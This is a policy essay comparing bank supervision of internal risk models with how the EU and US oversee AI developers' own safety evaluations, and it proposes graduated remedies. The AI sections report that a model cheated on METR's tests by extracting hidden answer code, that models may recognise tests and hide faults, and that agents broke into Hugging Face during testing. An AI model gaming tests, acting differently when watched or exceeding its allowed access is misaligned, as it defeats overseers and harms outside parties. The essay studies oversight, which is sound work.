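There seems to be no published study that isolates TRIM's effect on the accuracy of models or on lending. Such a study would be difficult. The ECB chose models that covered a lot of lending or looked weak, and a model chosen after performing badly will often do better afterwards even if nobody changes it. Banks that were not inspected also read the ECB's guide and changed their models, so they make a poor comparison group. The EBA's new modelling rules arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate from TRIM's.

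Beyer and Kund come closest to answering this question, with confidential data on 50 euro area banks, but they study what determines the size of a correction and don't test whether the models improved. Findings of the highest severity, F4, explained the size of the corrections, while the number of lesser findings made no measurable difference. Severe findings were especially common where a bank had broken the rules on data. The total effect of the corrections grew during the period because inspectors opened new findings faster than banks closed old ones. The data stop at the end of 2020, when many banks had barely begun their TRIM repairs.

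In its more recent yearly comparison of banks' estimates, the EBA (2026) reports that differences between banks' PDs narrowed for some types of loan between 2015 and 2024. Differences in LGDs showed no clear trend or narrowed only slightly. This is a little disappointing after the ECB's simulation, in which the TRIM corrections greatly reduced the spread of LGDs for large companies. However, the two exercises cover different banks and loans, so they don't contradict each other.

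Narrower differences would not prove that the estimates were right in any case, since floors produce them too. The EBA's report contains a useful illustration of this, because banks also estimate PD and LGD for their accounts, where the regulator's floors and safety margins don't apply:

| Mortgage LGD estimates in the EBA's sample | For capital requirements | For the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between banks (standard deviation as a share of the average) | 38% | 112% |
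| Typical level | 100 | About 50 |

The second row gives the median accounting estimate, with each bank's capital estimate set at 100. Much of the gap probably comes from a 10% floor on mortgage LGDs, which the EU has since lowered to 5%, and from the extra loss that banks must assume in a downturn. So the capital figures are more cautious and more alike than the accounting figures, partly because regulators required it. This makes depositors safer, but it doesn't mean that the banks have learned to predict losses.

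In the same report, the EBA warns that PD estimates may be becoming less conservative. Default rates on most retail loans have risen since 2022, but in some portfolios the average PD has risen by less. Some lag is normal, because a PD is based on a long-run average, but the EBA wants supervisors to check that the averages still include enough bad years.

EBA staff have tested accuracy more directly by comparing estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults across European banks (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*). The consultancy Iason reports that between 3% and 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized companies had a miscalibrated PD, depending on the test, and that the share was declining. Correcting the errors would lower Tier 1 capital ratios across the system by only 0.04 to 0.1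 percentage points.

The range is wide because it is hard to tell whether high defaults come from a bad model or a bad year. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with a true PD of 2%, so it should expect 20 defaults a year. If the borrowers default independently, as the standard binomial test assumes, the bank will have 28 or more defaults in about one year out of twenty. But companies tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.05, a third of the value in the Basel mortgage formula, the bank will have about 42 or more defaults in one year out of twenty. A year with 35 defaults would therefore fail the standard test even if the model's PD was right.

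These results are encouraging and fit the view that years of inspections and repairs have helped. Iason attributes the decline to better data and more conservative calibration. The figures don't show how much each contributed, which matters because better data improve a model, while conservative calibration may only raise its estimates.

### The supervisor misses the flaw

Banks and supervisors can correct only the flaws they notice. In the study by Behn and colleagues, German supervisors had examined every IRB model before approving it, but the models still understated defaults.

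In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, exceeded its VaR limit because of a large position in credit derivatives. At the end of the month the bank gave the unit a new VaR model, which roughly halved the reported figure and brought it back under the limit. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that JPMorgan had told its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about the breach and the coming model change, and that the supervisor didn't challenge either at the time. The new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and it contained calculation errors. The bank abandoned it in May. The trades lost about USD 6.2 billion, as Begley and colleagues note.

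The supervisor could have been suspicious without understanding the model, because the VaR had halved through a change of method while the position was growing. A supervisor can catch this by asking for the old and new results side by side whenever a change lowers the figure by more than a few percent. The ECB's new floor on credit risk changes goes further, since a bank can't benefit from a large reduction until inspectors have looked at it.

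Back-testing would also expose an error of this size fairly quickly. If daily results are normally distributed, a bank that reports half its true VaR will have an overshooting about every eight trading days and reach five in two months, while a bank that reports 80% of its true VaR will take about eight months to reach five. Back-testing can take years to expose errors in credit models, so supervisors have to rely on comparisons between banks, like the one Plosser and Santos made, and on floors that work even if nobody finds the flaw.

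In Beyer and Kund's data, banks with more spare capital received larger corrections, and banks with higher loan losses received smaller ones. Riskier banks may need smaller corrections because they have more defaults from which to build a good model, and some banks may seem well capitalised only because their models understate risk. But supervisors might also be more lenient with banks that can't afford a correction. If so, the remedies would be weakest at the banks with the most reason to understate risk.

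### The penalty arrives in a crisis

Market crashes cause overshootings, so the automatic part of the VaR multiplier rises when banks are already losing money. Take the bank from the earlier example, with an average VaR of EUR 20 million, an average stressed VaR of EUR 45 million and both multipliers at 3.5 because of poor model quality. Now suppose a crash doubles its VaR and causes six overshootings:

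| | Capital requirement |
|---|---|
| Before the crash | EUR 227.5 million |
| VaR doubles to EUR 40 million | EUR 297.5 million |
| Six overshootings add 0.5 to each multiplier | EUR 340 million |
| The supervisor removes the 0.5 for model quality | EUR 297.5 million |

The last row roughly describes what the ECB did in April 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. It temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that reflects model quality, to offset the automatic increase, and said it would review the decision after six months. The EU then changed the law so that supervisors could let banks leave out overshootings from 2020 and 2021 that weren't due to faults in their models.

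The case for relief is strong. When nearly every bank has overshootings in the same week, they are weak evidence about any one bank's model. Higher requirements can also do damage. In *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation*, Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues (2026) found that, in a large shock from outside the financial system, banks using internal models cut lending more sharply as they approached their minimum capital requirements, and that this affected the wider economy.

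A bank that expects regulators to relax the penalty for overshootings in every crisis has less to fear from a bad model. Begley and colleagues also found that the link between low capital and overshootings was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Regulators therefore relax the penalty when banks have most to gain from understating risk.

A multiplier can't fall below 3, so the ECB could give relief by lowering it only to banks that, like the one in the table, had an increase for poor model quality. A bank with a good model and no such increase got no relief this way. Leaving out overshootings targets relief better, provided the supervisor checks whether other banks with similar positions had them too. If one bank has twelve and its competitors have four, market conditions explain only some of the twelve.

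Supervisors can avoid part of the dilemma by correcting models in good years, when banks can build up capital from profits. But this requires supervisors to act on flaws that haven't yet caused losses, when banks' objections are most convincing.

### The add-on becomes a price

A bank that can choose between using an accurate model and risking a penalty will compare the costs. According to Begley and colleagues, a bank that understates its risk saves capital today and may never get caught, but it risks a higher requirement later, when it may find capital cheaper to raise.

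The VaR multiplier deters small understatements better than large ones. The table assumes normally distributed results, an average year and no other action by the supervisor. It shows capital as a multiple of the bank's true VaR.

| Share of true VaR reported | Overshootings per year | Capital before the penalty | Multiplier after the penalty | Capital after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 or 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
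| 80% | 8 | 2.4 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| 67% | 15 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 31 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.0 |

The penalty eventually offsets a 20% understatement of VaR, as it does under the new trading-book rules. But even at the maximum penalty, a bank that understates VaR by half needs a third less capital than one that reports it accurately. The automatic addition stops rising at ten overshootings, so it is no larger for worse models.

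No supervisor would respond to 31 overshootings at a bank only by raising the multiplier. It can also add an increase for poor quality, order the bank to repair the model or withdraw the permission. These other powers therefore provide most of the deterrence for serious errors.

Credit models have a similar problem. Suppose the model for the EUR 10 billion mortgage book produces a capital requirement of EUR 120 million, when an accurate model would produce EUR 150 million, and the supervisor adds EUR 10 million. If capital costs six percentage points a year more than debt, the add-on costs the bank EUR 600,000 a year. Repairing the model would replace the add-on with an increase of EUR 30 million, which would cost EUR 1.8 million a year, plus the cost of the repair. The bank therefore saves money by keeping the add-on indefinitely instead of repairing the model.

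A larger add-on reverses the incentive, but perhaps not by enough to make the bank repair the model. With an add-on of EUR 40 million, the bank needs EUR 160 million of capital, and repairing the model would save EUR 10 million of that, worth EUR 600,000 a year. If the repair costs EUR 5 million, it takes more than eight years to pay for itself. The supervisor could raise the add-on further, but it would then be well above any honest estimate of the model's error, and the bank could fairly call it a fine.

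An add-on should usually come with an order to repair the model by a deadline, and missing the deadline should have consequences. The ECB normally attaches such orders, and Westpac repaired its models when it had a deadline and stood to lose its permission. Fines play little part at present. According to Beyer and Kund, the ECB's sanctions from its first years as a supervisor to the end of 2020 totalled EUR 44.3 million, while its model corrections required tens of billions of euros of capital.

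### Repair takes years, and some banks give up

In 2016 the EBA began its programme to make banks' models more consistent. By September 2025 a growing share of the important models fully complied with its guidelines on PD and LGD, but a "non-negligible proportion" still needed material changes. The rules may change again before a bank has rebuilt a model and obtained approval for it.

The trade body AFME (2026), which represents banks in Europe's wholesale markets, argues that several modelling and data requirements are out of proportion to their benefit for safety. Its examples include the rules for identifying downturns and for using data from banks that a lender has acquired. The European Banking Federation (EBF) warns that more detailed rules would add complexity "without necessarily improving consistency". It wants regulators to rely more on principles and to expect less of models for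 loans that rarely default.

The complaint about small portfolios is plausible, although both bodies represent banks that would gain from lighter rules. In the mortgage example, the model frees EUR 160 million of capital, which saves EUR 9.6 million a year at the same cost of capital, enough to pay for a good team. With the same proportional saving, a EUR 300 million portfolio would save less than EUR 300,000 a year, which might cover two or three salaries before any spending on data or audit.

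The share of performing loans and other exposures that EU banks model under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach has fallen below 50%, according to the EBA. It is 57.6% at the largest institutions and 13.3% at the others. These measures are probably only one cause of the fall, since the Basel reforms also reduced the capital a bank can save by using a model.

Supervisors can argue that some of these models were never worth having because the banks had too few defaults to build them on. Behn and colleagues also found that estimated probabilities of default understated risk much more under the advanced internal ratings-based approach, which lets banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, than under the foundation version. On that evidence, a bank that gives up its own estimates of loss given default saves money and has one less opportunity for error.

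The case for detailed rules is weaker than the case for fewer models. A precise rule lets an inspector show that a calculation is wrong, and inspectors found many wrong calculations during TRIM. But each new rule can make an existing model non-compliant without making it less accurate. If Beyer and Kund are right that a few severe faults, often in the data, account for most of the capital effect, supervisors could drop many minor requirements with little loss of safety.

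## What can regulators do today when an AI developer's evaluations are unreliable?

The European Commission can test an AI model itself, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and make the developer withdraw the model from the EU market. As of early December 2026, it appears to have used only its mildest power, requesting information. American state laws mainly let authorities fine developers that break rules on disclosure and reporting. They don't seem to let an authority replace a developer's evaluation with a better one.

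### How developers use their own tests

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer might give the model a set of programming tasks, ask it to break into a practice network, or check whether it stays within the limits of its instructions. The developer uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote itself, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. Other large developers have similar policies.

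The developer therefore chooses the test, runs it, scores it and interprets the score. A bank with an internal model does much of this too, but only after a supervisor has approved the model. In the EU and the US, no authority has to approve an AI developer's tests before the developer relies on them.

Evaluation errors are dangerous when they make a model look less capable or better behaved than it is, because the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Errors in the other direction also cause problems.

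### How a result can mislead

METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

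| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester excludes the four attempts that involved cheating. The estimated time horizon is therefore below 20 hours, above 20 hours or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

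None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates also extrapolate far beyond the tasks tested.

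METR didn't consider any of the figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. This was sensible, but it meant that the outside check relied partly on the developer's own results when METR's measurement had failed.

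The tasks can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers replace that popular programming test, which had leaked into models' training data, with SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and some models had copied solutions from the software projects' history instead of solving the tasks.

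These faults push the score in opposite directions. If no model could pass the broken 30% of tasks, a model that scored 63% overall would have solved 90% of the valid ones. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at a score of 80% would never apply them, because no model could score above 70%. Copied solutions would raise the score. Without an audit, readers of the published result can't tell which effect is larger.

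Companies rarely decide whether to release a model on a programming score alone. But OpenAI says that it tracks programming capabilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to use.

Some models can also recognise a test, and if they behave better in tests than in ordinary use, the results will be too reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean that a model has few faults or that it hid them. Banks' default data don't have this problem, because whether borrowers repay doesn't depend on which model the bank is checking.

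Finally, tests can cause damage. During OpenAI's testing in July 2026, more than 700 of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another large developer, reported similar incidents. These cases led to the first real use of the EU's powers.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and imposes the strictest duties on those whose models pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these rules. The relevant powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the version that the Commission consolidated in July 2026.

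| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and other information | When it needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to the source code | When the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance with certain duties, mitigation of a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | When "necessary and appropriate", and for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
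| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, which includes refusing access or ignoring a measure under Article 93 |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence that escalates from requests for information to evaluations and then further steps. A developer that ignores a request for measures under Article 93 can face a fine, up to a maximum of EUR 600 million for a developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion.

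Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a power to reject a developer's evaluation. The Commission can run a better test and act on the result without having to prove that the developer's test was wrong. But no article lets it correct the developer's figure directly, the way a bank supervisor does when it multiplies a bank's estimated probability of default by 1.2.

The power to run a test is also less useful if the test doesn't work. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards and the raw text of the model's reasoning, and still couldn't produce a reliable estimate. Suppose the AI Office got the same three estimates. At 11.3 hours, the model would be about as capable as an existing competitor and would raise little new concern. At 270 hours, it would be far beyond anything on the market. The Commission would have to argue that the uncertainty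 is itself a "serious and substantiated concern", and the developer would probably reply that a failed measurement can't substantiate a concern. No provision in these articles settles which side should prevail when the evidence is this uncertain.

The Commission might avoid this argument by restricting or withdrawing the model, because Article 93 doesn't make those measures conditional on an evaluation. Oddly, the most severe measures have fewer explicit conditions than mitigation. But EU authorities have to act proportionately, so a court would be unlikely to accept a withdrawal based on little more than a suspicion about a test.

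Article 93 also has a gap. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using methods that reflect the state of the art, but the clause in Article 93 that lets the Commission request compliance mentions only Articles 53 and 54. On a literal reading, the Commission can't use that clause to order a developer to redo a poor evaluation. It can fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or do its own evaluation and then request mitigation. The gap is probably small, since a developer that expects a fine has good reason to redo the evaluation. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

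A fine under Article 101 suits careless or dishonest evaluations much better than honest mistakes. It would be hard to call a developer negligent for using a programming test before anyone knew that 30% of its tasks were broken, but the case for negligence would be much stronger if the developer still relied on the same scores a year after the audit that found the problem. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

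Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that this exemption puts the recent incidents outside the Act. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will apply them if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

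Even if the official is right, the exemption limits what the Commission can do about an unreliable test. A developer decides on safeguards before release, when the Commission generally can't make the developer wait for a better result. The Commission can demand an explanation once the model is on the market. This may be enough for flaws the developer can repair quickly, but it is less useful if the model has already helped someone carry out an attack.

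### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Detailed rules for its evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover, for instance, how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts.

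The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some of them, the office asked about the security of the models, independent external evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The answers about external evaluations may show the office which developers rely mainly on their own tests.

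In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. "Investigating" may overstate how far the process had gone, because in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described investigations as a possible next step after requests for information.

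ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also said the Commission had sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report can't solve that problem, and a fine for misleading information won't help much if the developer believes its report.

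The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed to the questions. The companies also had to explain what they had changed in their risk assessments after the incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. This is the closest the Commission is known to have come to questioning an evaluation method. There is no public sign that it has run an evaluation under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined the developer of such a model.

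Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is reluctant to use these powers, but it may not have the staff to use them often. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The ECB's teams for inspecting bank models had eight or nine people each, so 40 people could form four or five such teams if they did nothing else. The office can hire outside experts, as the ECB did, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

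### What the American states can do

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, must be audited if their revenue exceeded USD 500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to be audited and to have a safety framework begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluations, and handles the risks of using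 a model inside the company (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Covering internal use is valuable because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the state receives a copy of the audit report, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it. The attorney general can seek up to USD 1 million for a first violation and up to USD 3 million for each later one. For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of its revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

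A compliance audit can leave a bad evaluation in place. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a programming test before every release. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score correctly and published the required summary. The developer has kept its promise even if 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The auditor could go further if the developer had also promised to check its tests for errors or to let outsiders repeat them. How much the auditor can check therefore depends on what the developer chooses to write, and a vague framework will be easier to comply with.

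The Illinois law therefore punishes breaches and makes evaluations more visible, but it doesn't appear to let the state substitute its own result or delay a model's release until the developer has a better one. Publishing summaries of risk assessments may still help, because outside researchers can then criticise weak ones.

California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, work in much the same way but don't require an audit. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report serious incidents to the state. An authority can act if a developer fails to publish its framework or makes a false statement, but it has much less basis for acting if the developer has honestly published the result of a poor test. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the largest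 developers will operate in all three states.

Two California bills from 2025 are about who checks AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence in some lawsuits. A certifier could presumably reject a model with unreliable evaluations, in which case the developer would lose the legal protection but could still release the model. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This would help a regulator discount a bad auditor's work, though it wouldn't directly affect the developer's own evaluation. Neither bill had produced a compulsory audit by the time Illinois passed its law.

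### Promises and pauses

The main federal instrument is an agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could challenge a company's evaluation, but the accord gives the government no legal power to reject the evaluation or punish a company that ignores its auditor.

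Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed closer checking in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could find problems that ordinary tests before release miss. METR wrote that such tests can't show whether a model is learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests, incidents and earlier versions of the model, and might notice that a developer had run five tests and published the best result.

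But access doesn't make an evaluator independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An embedded evaluator on similar terms could warn the company about an unreliable result, but the company would decide whether to act on it and perhaps whether anyone else heard about the warning.

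In 2026, AI companies paused training and held back a model without any regulator ordering them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic temporarily paused some of its riskier training and its external cyber evaluations.

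The shelved release is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result even when this costs it money. It is less reassuring about tests that miss a problem, because the developer then sees no reason to stop. If OpenAI's tests had missed this one, the Commission could probably have stepped in only once the model was on the EU market or had escaped, and the state laws would have given OpenAI no obvious reason to wait.

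## Would a graduated scale of remedies work for AI developers?

A graduated scale of remedies could work for AI models that run on their developers' own servers, because the developer can restrict access to such a model or switch it off. It would work much less well for models that anyone can download. In both cases, the law would first have to require developers to get permission to assess their own models, because regulators now have no such permission to limit or withdraw.

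### What each banking remedy would look like

| Remedy for a bank | Counterpart for an AI developer | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The developer repairs a faulty test by a deadline while the model stays on the market | An authority that can inspect tests and order repairs |
| Condition | The developer may release the model only once it has run a specified test or added a safeguard | Power to hold up a release |
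| Limitation | Only vetted customers may use the model until the developer has repaired the test | A model that runs on the developer's servers |
| Multiplier | The developer multiplies the measured capability by a safety factor before comparing it with a threshold | A numerical scale and evidence for the factor |
| Capital add-on | The developer adds a fixed safeguard, such as human review of all hacking requests, whatever the test result | A judgement about what the test missed |
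| Floor | A new model keeps at least its predecessor's safeguards until outsiders have tested it | A record of each model's safeguards |
| Partial use | Outside tests or default safeguards replace the developer's own tests for one risk | Competent testers or an agreed default |
| Revocation | Outside tests or default safeguards replace the developer's own tests for every risk | A law that makes self-assessment a permission |

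A regulator could combine several of these remedies. Suppose a developer's test for cyberattacks contains many broken tasks, but its test for biological weapons is sound. The regulator could let the developer offer the model to 200 vetted security firms, give the developer three months to repair the cyber test, and allow a public release once the repaired test gives an acceptable result. If the developer missed the deadline, an outside tester would take over the cyber evaluation, while the developer would keep assessing biological risks itself.

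Parts of a graduated scale already exist as voluntary commitments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of safeguards include staged access, in which vetted users get a model first and others follow gradually. Signatories also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable, though each developer judges for itself whether they are.

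The floor in the table resembles the ECB's 98% floor on changed bank models, though it would protect less because a new AI model is usually more capable than its predecessor and may need stronger safeguards. The floor would still stop a developer from dropping a safeguard because of a reassuring test that nobody else has checked.

A developer could lose the right to assess its own models without going out of business. A bank that loses its model permission keeps lending under the standardised approach. A developer could likewise keep selling models, with an outside body's results or a default set of safeguards replacing its own conclusions. This is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it gives the regulator a serious threat that falls well short of a ban.

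The regulator would need testers it could trust. Outside evaluators currently sign contracts with the companies they check, which can create a conflict of interest, as a California legislator pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. A regulator could choose a tester from such a registry and bill the developer, so the tester wouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract.

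### How large should the safety margin be?

Suppose a safeguard applies to any model that can do at least 8 hours of autonomous work, and the developer measures 5 hours. Multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5 gives 7.5 hours, so the safeguard doesn't apply, but a factor of 2 gives 10 hours, so it does. The safeguard applies at any factor of 1.6 or more.

The developer shouldn't choose the factor, since it would save money by choosing 1.5. But the EU code leaves the choice to the developer. Signatories must include a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and for uncertainties such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

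That record of accuracy is the best place to start. Imagine that outsiders later retested five of the developer's earlier models and found time horizons 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1 times as long as the developer had reported:

| Aim | Factor | Adjusted result | Does the safeguard apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the middle case | 1.3 | 6.5 hours | No |
| Cover four cases out of five | 1.6 | 8 hours | Yes |
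| Cover all five | 2.1 | 10.5 hours | Yes |

The testers can supply the ratios, but a regulator answerable to the public should decide how often the public should accept an underestimate, ideally before it knows which developer will benefit. It should also publish the method. A developer whose tests became more accurate would then get a smaller factor, much as a bank can lower its VaR multiplier by fixing its model.

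Five cases are limited evidence, and the next model may mislead its testers in a new way. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating. With a margin that large, the 8-hour safeguard would apply to any model measured at 20 minutes. A margin is suitable when a test's results are somewhat too low, but if the test has failed, the regulator needs a different test or a default.

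A multiplier doesn't work for some results. Doubling a success rate of 60% gives 120%, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold instead.

A safety factor also works less smoothly for a developer than for a bank. If a supervisor raises the factor on a bank's LGD from 1.5 to 2, the capital requirement rises by a third. For the developer in the example, a factor between 1 and 1.59 changes nothing, while a factor of 1.6 triggers the whole safeguard, so the two sides would fight hard over a difference of 0.01. More steps would help, such as closer monitoring from 4 hours, restricted access from 8 and no public release from 16.

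### What people have proposed

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* starts from bank supervision. A law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They could respond with informal guidance, a delayed release, required changes to the model or, in extreme cases, a revoked licence.

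This would create the revocable permission that current law lacks. It would also give officials a lot of discretion, and Wills accepts that they might use it arbitrarily or defer too much to companies that pay far better than the government.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies more of Basel III's arithmetic to models that developers use internally. The main measure multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can reach. A higher result leads to tighter controls, such as an isolated network, fewer tools or slower deployment.

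A developer could understate the factors, so Mehta wants standard tables for assigning them, disclosure of both the developer's result and the standard one, and outside audits. For example, if a model has 100 units of compute and a reach of 0.5, a developer's autonomy figure of 0.3 would give a result of 15, while a standard figure of 0.6 would give 30. A floor at Basel's 72.5% of the standard result would require the developer to count at least 21.75. The floor would correct an understated estimate without proof of bad faith, but only if 0.6 is a reasonable figure, and nobody has tested the tables on real models yet.

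*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) comes closest to proposing a graduated scale. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms under a government agency's supervision. The proposed AI body would order extra testing for a borderline model and stricter monitoring for a repeat offender. The supervising agency would focus on major violations that might justify suspending a released model or imposing a large fine.

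Other proposals would have the government decide before a model is released. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US procedure for certifying aircraft designs. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, and developers that broke the rules would face daily fines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives regulators more options between approval and refusal. If tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

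*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers that opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Withdrawing the certificate would then work rather like revoking a bank's model permission, because the developer would lose a valuable protection.

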